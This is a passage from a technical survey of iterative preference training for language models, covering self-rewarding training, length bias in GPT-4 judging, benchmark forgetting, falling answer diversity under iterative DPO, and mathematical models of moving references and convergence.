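M3's responses are 2.3 times as long as M1's, and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses when it acts as a judge. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains. The growth could have started with the grading prompt, which awards several of its points for covering more of the question and requires the absence of extraneous material only for the fifth. If the model gives long responses slightly higher scores, they tend to become the chosen ones. DPO then makes the next model's responses longer, and the following round starts from those longer responses.

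Length alone can produce differences as large as the one between M1 and M3. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same June 2023 GPT-4 model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 9.4% when asked to be concise and 23.2% when asked for detail, a range that covers the entire rise from M1 to M3. The effect was smaller for weaker models. GPT-3.5 moved from 7.4% to 12.8%, and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model only from 2.0% to 2.9%.

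Dubois and colleagues therefore proposed a length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rate. This raised the correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

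The length correction came out three months after the self-rewarding experiment. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares its models with M1 to M3 but lists only raw win rates for those three. The correction is imperfect too, since the length-controlled rate for the same GPT-4 model still moved from 21.6% to 33.8% between the two instructions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar shift, from 23% to 29%, when only the requested length changed. The correction also needs both short and long responses from each model to fit its regression, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the concern that the regression's estimates may be wrong for a model whose responses have all become much longer.

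Other evidence suggests that longer responses don't fully explain the gains. Yuan and colleagues themselves compared responses to 50 instructions, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models beat the instructions-only model by growing margins. This is weak support, because human raters can also favour longer responses. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more convincing replication, with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%, while mean length grew by only 42%. Self-rewarding can therefore produce real improvement by this measure, but how much of M3's gain was real is unknown.

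### Standard benchmarks in later experiments

If longer responses caused the benchmark losses, controlling length should prevent them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a partial test. They ran three rounds on OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. Their loss adds a length term to DPO:

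$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round, each pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 under ordinary DPO. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

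Without the penalty, responses reached about 5,600 characters by round 3, and the raw win rate (57.6%) was 12 points above the length-controlled one (45.5%). With the penalty, responses stayed near 2,000 characters and both win rates were about 50%, but GSM8K still fell from 73.7 after round 1 to 65.8 after round 3, and HellaSwag fell in every round, from 82.8 to 78.3. ARC and TruthfulQA rose, so the six-benchmark average ended less than a point below the starting model's.

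The growing length of responses to chat prompts cannot explain that fall in mathematics, but the penalty might, for instance by discouraging the model from writing out its working. Nearly all of the fall came in round 2, when Liu and colleagues first applied the penalty and also switched from an existing set of responses to the model's own. They did not publish these benchmarks for the version without a penalty, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

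Wu and colleagues changed the loss differently in SPPO, which treats training as a game between the model and its previous version. For each response, SPPO estimates the probability $P$ of beating the previous model's average response, then fits the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ to the target $\eta(P-\tfrac12)$ by minimising $[\rho(y)-\eta(P-\tfrac12)]^2$. A winning response must gain probability to reach its target, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser.

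In the earlier numerical example, DPO assigned the same loss of 0.403 when the log-ratios were +2 and −5 as when they were −3 and −10. If the winner always beats the loser, setting $\beta = 1/\eta$ and multiplying the SPPO loss for the pair by $\beta^2$ gives $[\beta\rho(y_w)-\tfrac12]^2+[\beta\rho(y_l)+\tfrac12]^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.09 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, where the chosen response has lost probability.

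Wu and colleagues ran three rounds each of SPPO and iterative DPO on Mistral 7B, and three rounds of SPPO on Llama 3 8B. The judge was a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, and each round used about 20,000 new prompts. The table compares GSM8K scores across all these experiments.

| | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 | – | – |
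| Liu and colleagues, length-regularized DPO | OpenChat 3.5 7B | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, iterative DPO | Mistral 7B | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO | Mistral 7B | 41.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 42.7 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO | Llama 3 8B | 75.9 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, self-rewarding | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

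The two Mistral runs are the cleanest comparison because they share a starting model, prompts and judge. The GSM8K score fell 9.6 points with DPO and rose 0.8 with SPPO, so the choice of loss function probably matters. The DPO run also shows signs of over-optimisation. In round 3 the small preference model still ranked the newest policy above the previous one, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.2% to 22.3%, while SPPO's kept rising, to 28.5%. SPPO's average over six benchmarks fell in the third round on Mistral, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be an alignment tax. On Llama 3 8B, its average rose every round, from 68.4 to 70.3.

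The last row of the table is the best evidence that forgetting is not inevitable. After four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than at the start on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and the coding test HumanEval. Wang and colleagues used half the peak learning rate of the Llama 2 experiment, and responses lengthened much less. Either difference might explain the better result, as might the newer model or the different seed data.

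### Why the training signal fades

Self-rewarding gains tend to shrink after a few rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs, because as the model improves, its worst response to a prompt improves along with its best, and the two become harder to tell apart. In their Llama 3.1 8B run, the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two responses in each pair shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

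Similar responses weaken the DPO gradient. A training step widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by $\eta\beta s\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, where $\eta$ is now the step size again and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that

$$\|g_w-g_l\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations and $C$ depends on the pair. If $C$ stays the same and the distance between the representations falls by a factor of three, the upper limit on the widening falls by a factor of nine. The weight $s$ cannot compensate, because it never exceeds 1.

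Wang and colleagues' remedy takes the chosen and rejected responses from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. The best of the current model's responses becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model writes a response with a higher grade than the chosen one, that response replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs. Because each round needs two training runs, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training.

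On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Four rounds with the old rejected responses but no future model reached 25.7%, so the old responses account for most of the improvement. The full method also raised the GSM8K score to 56.3 and the HumanEval score from 22.0 to 26.2.

The fading signal may matter less for large models. With ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 70B's scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose steadily over four rounds: 26.2, 29.2, 34.8 and 38.9. The new method reached 40.1, a much smaller advantage than it had at 8 billion parameters.

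The model may also keep changing when the signal is weak. Many optimisers rescale small gradients, so training may continue in a noisier direction. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of very similar responses shifted a lot of probability to unwanted responses.

Labels are also less reliable when the two responses in a pair are similar. Suppose the judge's error when comparing two responses has a standard deviation of half a point. It then picks the better response 96% of the time when the true gap is 0.9 points, but only 58% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and DPO still treats both labels as certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that forcing a choice between similar responses builds up bias over the rounds, particularly in models of around 7 billion parameters. They compare the current model's ranking with the previous round's and soften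 the labels when the two disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's written grades and the reward implied by its DPO log-ratios often favour different responses in the same pair.

### A theory of why self-rewarding can work

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse the process mathematically. In their model the reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(y|x)=\log\pi_t(y|x)$, and each round uses the current model as the reference. Substituting these into the closed-form solution given earlier yields

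$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Each ideal round therefore sharpens the distribution. With $\beta=1$, it squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one. Three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and after three rounds the first has 0.98. The first answer gains probability because it was already the most likely, whether or not it is correct.

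Fu and colleagues measure a model's starting quality by

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response always has probability 0.5, $\kappa_t$ is 2, and if it always has probability 0.01, $\kappa_t$ is 100. A "poor" starting model is thus one with little confidence in its favourite answer.

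For a single round with $n$ pairs, they prove that in some hard cases the favourite answer stays at or below probability 0.5 on a share of prompts of at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models training can choose from. No algorithm can avoid this. For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper bound, leaving out logarithmic factors:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le1-\delta\big]\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}\Big),$$

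where $q=1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$ is always less than 1.

The bound rests on three main assumptions. Training must be able to reach the ideal model in each round. The model's most likely answer must have probability at least $c$ on every prompt and in every round. Its log-probability must also exceed that of the second most likely answer by at least $\gamma$.

The second term in the brackets represents the influence of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start because the early rounds make the model consistent with itself, after which only the number of pairs limits performance.

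The definitions considerably weaken this conclusion. Because the minimum that defines $c$ includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and removing it can at most halve the bound. Poor initial confidence still affects the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow.

The bound is also uninformative for long responses, so the theory fits short answers better. If the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9, a 250-token response has a probability below 4 in a trillion. With the 3,964 pairs that trained M2, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then in the thousands, and an upper limit on a probability excludes nothing if it is above 1.

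The training it describes also differs from the Llama 2 experiment. M1 and M2 graded responses against written criteria, and those grades need not agree with log-probability, which Fu and colleagues use as the reward. Their model also gives all responses the same length, so it cannot represent the growth from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. If lengths could vary, shorter responses would tend to get higher rewards, because every extra token lowers the log-probability. The bound concerns only confidence on prompts like those used in training, so it neither predicts nor rules out the losses on ARC and Natural Questions.

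## Falling diversity in iterative DPO on mathematics and code

When a program can check the answers, few are misjudged, and repeated rounds of DPO usually raise accuracy, as they did for Pang and colleagues on GSM8K. The model may be solving problems it could not solve before, or it may be more reliably solving problems it used to solve only some of the time. Greater reliability is useful, but it can come with a narrower range of solutions, which pass@1 does not measure.

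In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tried to find out which was happening. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (short Python programs). In each round they sampled 50 answers per problem and used the known solutions to mark each answer right or wrong.

They compared three procedures. Iterative SFT trains only on the right answers, iterative DPO pairs right answers with wrong ones, and a mixed procedure alternates between the two. All three begin with fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. Wu, Li and Liu count this as the first of five iterations, so iterative DPO has four rounds of DPO, each continuing from the previous round's weights. This table gives pass@1 for the SFT model and for the best later model under iterative DPO:

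| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 73.8 | 73.4 → 79.9 | 75.4 → 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 48.5 | 61.8 → 71.0 | 66.4 → 71.0 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 6.6 | 13.9 → 15.3 | 15.3 → 15.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

The gains on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K are clear. Some of the other gains could be due to chance, since MBPP has only 500 test problems and the table shows the best of several rounds. Accuracy generally levelled off or dipped slightly after the fourth or fifth iteration.

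### Selection among existing answers

Wu, Li and Liu then collected the test problems that a later version of Mistral 7B solved and the SFT model failed at pass@1, with one attempt per problem and no random sampling. When given up to 64 randomly sampled attempts at each of these "newly solved" problems, the SFT model solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select among answers it could already produce.

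The test is more convincing on MATH than on CommonsenseQA or GSM8K. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) found that Mistral 7B solves about 97% of GSM8K problems within 50 attempts, which leaves little room for new ability to show up. Mistral solves only about 60% of MATH problems within 50 attempts, yet the SFT model could still find correct answers to nearly all the newly solved ones.

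A model can also count as able to solve a problem that it rarely gets right. If it succeeds one time in twenty, it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Training it to give the right answer on the first attempt is a large improvement for most users. That improvement is limited, partly because a problem the model never solves produces no right answer to pair with a wrong one, so it contributes nothing to training.

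### More similar solutions

Next, Wu, Li and Liu measured how varied the 50 answers to each problem were, scoring right and wrong answers separately. They measured variety in wording with the distinct n-gram score. To measure variety in meaning, they converted each answer into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and subtracted the average similarity between pairs from one. For mathematics, they also calculated the share of equations that were unique.

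All three diversity measures fell over the iterations under all three training procedures, for both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than iterative SFT.

The fall in diversity among wrong answers is stronger evidence of narrowing than the fall among right answers. As accuracy rises, the model produces more right answers to each problem, and a larger set of texts repeats more phrases even if the model writes the same way as before. The set of wrong answers shrinks, which should raise its distinct n-gram score, but the score fell. Training therefore narrowed the model's overall approach to problems as well as removing mistakes.

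### Transfer to harder problems

For their last test, Wu, Li and Liu trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the mixed procedure lowered accuracy on these problems, while iterative DPO raised it. To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated

$$\text{disparity}=\frac{\text{pass@1 on level 1}-\text{pass@1 on level 5}}{\text{pass@1 on level 1}}.$$

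The disparity grew under all three procedures. Wu, Li and Liu read this as a sign that iterative DPO improves on simpler problems at the expense of harder ones, but the measure alone does not establish that. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 5% to 6% on level 5, the disparity would increase from 0.875 to 0.88, although the model had improved on both. A growing disparity shows that the benefit went mostly to easy problems, not that the model lost ability on hard ones.

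Wu, Li and Liu repeated the tests on Llama 2 70B, using only the mixed procedure on GSM8K and training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Diversity fell again, and most of the newly solved problems were again within the SFT model's reach. But accuracy on MATH improved, whereas the same procedure had reduced it for Mistral. Using a larger model or training fewer weights could explain the difference.

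Because the labels came from known answers, these experiments show that diversity can fall without a faulty judge. They can't show what happens when the judge is a person or a reward model with biases. None of the tests measure how many problems the later models can solve given many attempts, which would show whether the lost variety included approaches needed to solve some problems.

### When more attempts stop helping

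Suppose 80% of the problems in a set can be solved by setting up an equation and the other 20% only by working through cases. Whatever the problem, a model tries an equation 70% of the time and cases 30%. If it picks the right approach, the model carries it out correctly four times in five. Equations succeed more often overall, so training pushes the model toward them until it uses them 98% of the time.

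| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before training | 49.6% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Problems solved after training | 63.0% | 76.9% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

After training, the model does better than before with one or two attempts but worse with four or more. On problems that need casework, its chance of success per attempt dropped from 24% to 1.6%.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this crossover in a real model. Song and colleagues had Qwen 1.5 7B judge its own answers to GSM8K problems, fine-tuned it on the ones it judged correct, and repeated the process. Over the rounds, the model solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. The same happened on MATH. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise rare but correct answers, so the filter removes them.

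Qin and colleagues saw no such loss when they used known answers instead of the model's own judgement. They ran six rounds of DPO with an NLL term on Mistral 7B, using the previous round's model as the reference. Pass@1 rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 points on MATH. The solutions became less diverse from round to round, but pass@50 stayed roughly constant. More reliable judging may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

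Diversity also fell less on hard problems, where extra attempts are most useful. The diversity of the model's right answers fell by 19.7% on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, compared with 43.8% on problems it solved at least 80% of the time.

### Results on newer models

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5 7B, updating the reward model in each round. They compared a single answer with a majority vote, the most common of 64 sampled answers. The problems came from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and from Minerva Math, which was further from the training data.

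| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, single answer | 64.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| MATH500, majority of 64 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Minerva Math, single answer | 20.6 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| Minerva Math, majority of 64 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 37.5 |

On MATH500, the last two rounds raised single-answer accuracy by 3.2 points but left majority-vote accuracy unchanged. This is the pattern expected from selection, in which the model's first answer catches up with the answer it already gave most often. But on Minerva Math, majority-vote accuracy rose in every round, so selection does not fully explain the results. Majority voting also differs from pass@N, because it counts a right answer only when that answer is more common than any wrong one.

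Tu and colleagues measured pass@8 only for a single round of DPO. Depending on how they chose the pairs, that round raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by 9 to 12 points, while pass@8 went from 87.8% to between 87.6% and 88.8%.

In a longer run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B for six rounds. Progress had nearly stopped after three, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2, which makes less likely words more common. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2% over the whole run. They credit the more varied samples with part of the gain, but there was no run at constant temperature to check this against. They also found no sign of forgetting on two other tests. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.5% on mathematics problems in Chinese and from 58.3% to 59.3% on science and engineering questions.

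On newer models, entropy collapse is easier to find than a fall in pass@N. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics with DPO. The entropy of the next-word distribution fell substantially whether they updated the model that generated the responses after every training step or every 100 steps. It also fell under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses and favours those with above-average reward. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 47.4% to between 57% and 59%, compared with 53.7% for DPO on responses sampled once at the start.

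Entropy fell less when Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model on chat prompts, using a reward model to score the responses. But this training lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, so keeping entropy high does not protect against forgetting.

The range of problems a model can solve sometimes grows as well. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that coverage on MATH, with eight samples per problem, rose from 37% in the first iteration to 56% in the fourth and fifth. These figures are based on 7,500 problems, the size of MATH's training set, so the increase may partly reflect training on the same problems.

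### Objectives that preserve diversity

The KL penalty may be one cause of narrowing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO's use of reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy has stopped giving is not counted in that average. Suppose the reference model gives four answers with equal probability and the policy stops giving three of them. The reverse KL divergence is then only 1.39 nats, while the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, is infinite.

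The f-DPO methods replace reverse KL with forward KL or other divergences, which typically increases diversity but lowers quality somewhat. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss differently and reports that some versions improve both win rate and entropy over DPO.

An alternative is to reward entropy directly. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, add $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy to the usual objective. With $\beta$ as the KL coefficient, the ideal policy becomes

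$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\lambda}\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary DPO solution, in which two equally good answers keep the same relative probabilities, so an answer that was 100 times as likely as the other stays 100 times as likely. With a reward that depends only on correctness, the ideal solution would therefore not narrow the range of correct answers. The narrowing that Wu, Li and Liu found must come from how real training departs from this ideal. One likely reason is that common solutions appear in more of the sampled pairs, so training reinforces them more often.

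Yu and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, which makes the exponent 0.91 and reduces a ratio of 100 to about 66. If the reference were updated after each round, four ideal rounds would reduce the ratio to about 23.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on coding agents with 4 to 106 billion parameters, which fix reported faults in real software. On Qwen3-Coder 30B, the method's lead over ordinary multi-turn DPO widened as they allowed more attempts, up to 16, and used a separate procedure to pick the best one. Raising the sampling temperature instead made the results worse. These results come from a single round of preference training on a fixed dataset, and they leave repeated rounds to future work.

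Developers can also keep the DPO loss and choose the pairs differently. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the chosen response from those above a reward threshold and favours unusual ones, instead of always taking the highest-reward response. Qin and colleagues tested a related idea over six rounds. They pooled the responses from all rounds so far, removed extreme outliers, and repeatedly added whichever response made the selected set most varied.

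Their method maintained or increased diversity over the rounds, while ordinary iterative DPO reduced it. The added diversity had no consistent effect on how many problems the model could solve. On GSM8K with 50 samples per problem, the distinct n-gram score for correct answers was 0.448 with their method and 0.309 with ordinary iterative DPO, but pass@50 was slightly lower, at 97.2% compared with 97.5%. On MATH, pass@50 was three points higher with their method than with ordinary iterative DPO when they drew 10 samples per problem, and two points lower when they drew 50.

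*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation between diversity and pass@N without any training. Its sampling method produced more varied GSM8K solutions, but at equal diversity it solved no more problems than ordinary sampling when each problem was given ten attempts. Two solutions can differ in wording and still make the same mistake, so diversity scores are a poor substitute for measuring pass@N.

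Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that the objective can affect pass@N. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a Llama model's pass@8 at turning questions into database queries gradually collapsed under GRPO, but two versions that used other divergences kept it above its starting level. *SetPO* (2026) optimises for diversity across a set of responses and reports higher pass@N than its baselines on the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models. *GRPODropout* (2026) leaves some responses out of each update, which greatly reduced entropy collapse on Qwen3-4B. These methods update the policy from groups of scored responses, so their results may not carry over to DPO, which uses only pairs.

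## A mathematical model of repeated preference training

Most experiments with repeated preference training stop after three to six rounds, and many change several settings at once. A mathematical model can run for thousands of rounds, and researchers can vary the reference model, the source of the responses and the strength of the penalty separately. But such models simplify training a great deal. They usually treat one prompt at a time, so they can show how answers to that prompt become less varied, but not how a model forgets skills that other prompts need.

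### How rewards add up when the reference moves

The ideal policy after one round of KL-penalised training is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, then

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta},\qquad \pi_T\propto\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big).$$

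If the reward is the same in every round, $T$ rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with penalty $\beta/T$. For example, six rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are equivalent to one round at about $\beta=0.017$. If the reference instead stays at $\pi_0$, the ideal policy after round $T$ is $\pi_0\exp(r_T/\beta)$. This depends only on the latest reward, so the effects of successive rounds do not accumulate.

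*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) gives this sum for reinforcement learning in general, and *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives it for a model that handles images and text and trains on easy, medium and hard pairs in turn. The second paper presents it as an advantage that the KL divergence in the loss, which is measured from the reference, returns to zero at the start of each stage. However, the policy's distance from the original model does not return to zero.

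With a moving reference, rewards add up across rounds, so the judge's random errors partly cancel while its consistent errors build up. Over nine rounds, the true difference between two responses counts nine times in the sum, but independent random errors grow only about threefold. A consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, also counts nine times.

The equivalence holds only between ideal policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference model in RLHF led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the reward, and that the reward model was more accurate there. Resets also improved performance on TL;DR, a summarisation task. A moving reference may therefore have benefits that the closed form does not capture.

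### A model with changing samples and references

Chen and colleagues built a more general model that allows preferences no single reward can describe, and in which the responses the judge compares can change as the policy changes. They consider one prompt with $K$ possible responses. Each entry $P_{ij}$ of a preference matrix $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, with $P_{ii}=\tfrac12$ and $P_{ij}+P_{ji}=1$.

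For training they use identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that maximises the policy's chance of winning a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty. Its ideal policy has a simple formula for any preference matrix, whereas DPO's generally does not. One round changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1,i}\;\propto\;\pi_{t,i}^{\,\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\exp\!\Big(\eta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_{t,j}\Big),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{off}}.$$

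The sum over $j$ is the probability that response $i$ beats an opponent sampled from the mixture $\mu_t$. Developers control three numbers:

- $\alpha$ is the share by which the reference follows the current model. At 0 the reference stays at a fixed model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and at 1 it is always the previous round's model.
- $\lambda$ is the on-policy share of the samples. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, such as an older model.
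- $\eta$ is the step size, which corresponds to $1/\beta$ in DPO and replaces the paper's own $\beta$.

Pang and colleagues' recipe corresponds to $\alpha=\lambda=1$, and Dong and colleagues' fixed reference corresponds to $\alpha=0$. The target of SPPO, which fits each log-ratio to $\eta(P-\tfrac12)$, is exactly this update with $\alpha=\lambda=1$.

### Two responses

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and the judge prefers A 75% of the time. Against an opponent A, response A wins half the time and B a quarter of the time. Against an opponent B, A wins three quarters of the time and B half. Response A's advantage is therefore 0.25 whichever opponents the sampling supplies. With $\eta=2$, each round adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A over B, written $L$:

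$$L_{t+1}=\alpha L_t+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{ref}}+0.5.$$

If the starting policy and the fixed reference both split their probability evenly, $L_0$ and $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are zero. The table gives A's probability in percent.

| $\alpha$ | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.9 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 99.3 |
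| 1 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 100 |

With a fixed reference, repeating the round changes nothing. With $\alpha=0.5$, the log-odds rise from 0.5 toward a limit of 1, and with $\alpha=0.9$ toward a limit of 5. With a fully moving reference, they reach 5 in ten rounds and keep growing. For $\alpha<1$, the limit is $0.5/(1-\alpha)$, which a single round with step size $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ would also produce.

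After three rounds, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$ differ by only 2.3 points, so a three-round experiment could hardly distinguish a procedure that settles from one that continues until B disappears.

The judge makes no mistakes in this example. A quarter of the judgements favour B, perhaps because a quarter of users do, yet the policy ends up almost never writing it. Those users lose something if A and B are two ways of explaining a recipe, but not if B is a wrong answer to a sum.

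The model overstates the speed of the change. If DPO starts from even odds and trains to the optimum, the log-odds after one round are $\frac1\beta\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, and a fixed reference does not prevent this. Real policies move much less because developers usually make about one pass over the pairs instead of training to the optimum. The model is therefore a better guide to what accumulates than to how many rounds it takes.

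### What on-policy sampling changes

With only two responses, $\lambda$ has no effect. Add a poor response C, with $P_{AB}=0.70$, $P_{AC}=0.95$ and $P_{BC}=0.90$. The advantage of A over B in one round is now

$$0.20\,\mu_A+0.20\,\mu_B+0.05\,\mu_C.$$

If the judge sees all three equally often, A's advantage over B is 0.15. Once C is no longer sampled, the advantage rises to 0.20, because A and B both nearly always beat C and comparisons with C do little to separate them. With $\eta=2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the final odds of A over B rise from about 20 to 1 to about 55 to 1. On-policy sampling thus helps cause the concentration and then strengthens it. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for preferences in which a small group of good responses compete with each other and all beat a long tail of poor ones.

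The effect can also be beneficial. If the probabilities are instead $P_{AB}=0.60$, $P_{AC}=0.60$ and $P_{BC}=0.95$, response A still beats both others, but B beats C much more often than A does. With equal sampling, B wins 62% of its comparisons and A only 57%, so training favours B even though A is the overall winner. As C becomes rare, training comes to favour A, because A beats B directly. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the overall winner first for every preference matrix, while a distribution suited to the particular matrix can. This is a reason to sample from an improving policy, in addition to the better coverage that Dong and colleagues argue for.

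None of this applies to ideal DPO when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution in this case only. Each round then adds the same reward, so the long-run behaviour is that of the simple sum.

### Convergence, oscillation and collapse

The first long-run result is a condition for stability. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a single end point, whatever its starting point, if

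$$\alpha+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1.$$

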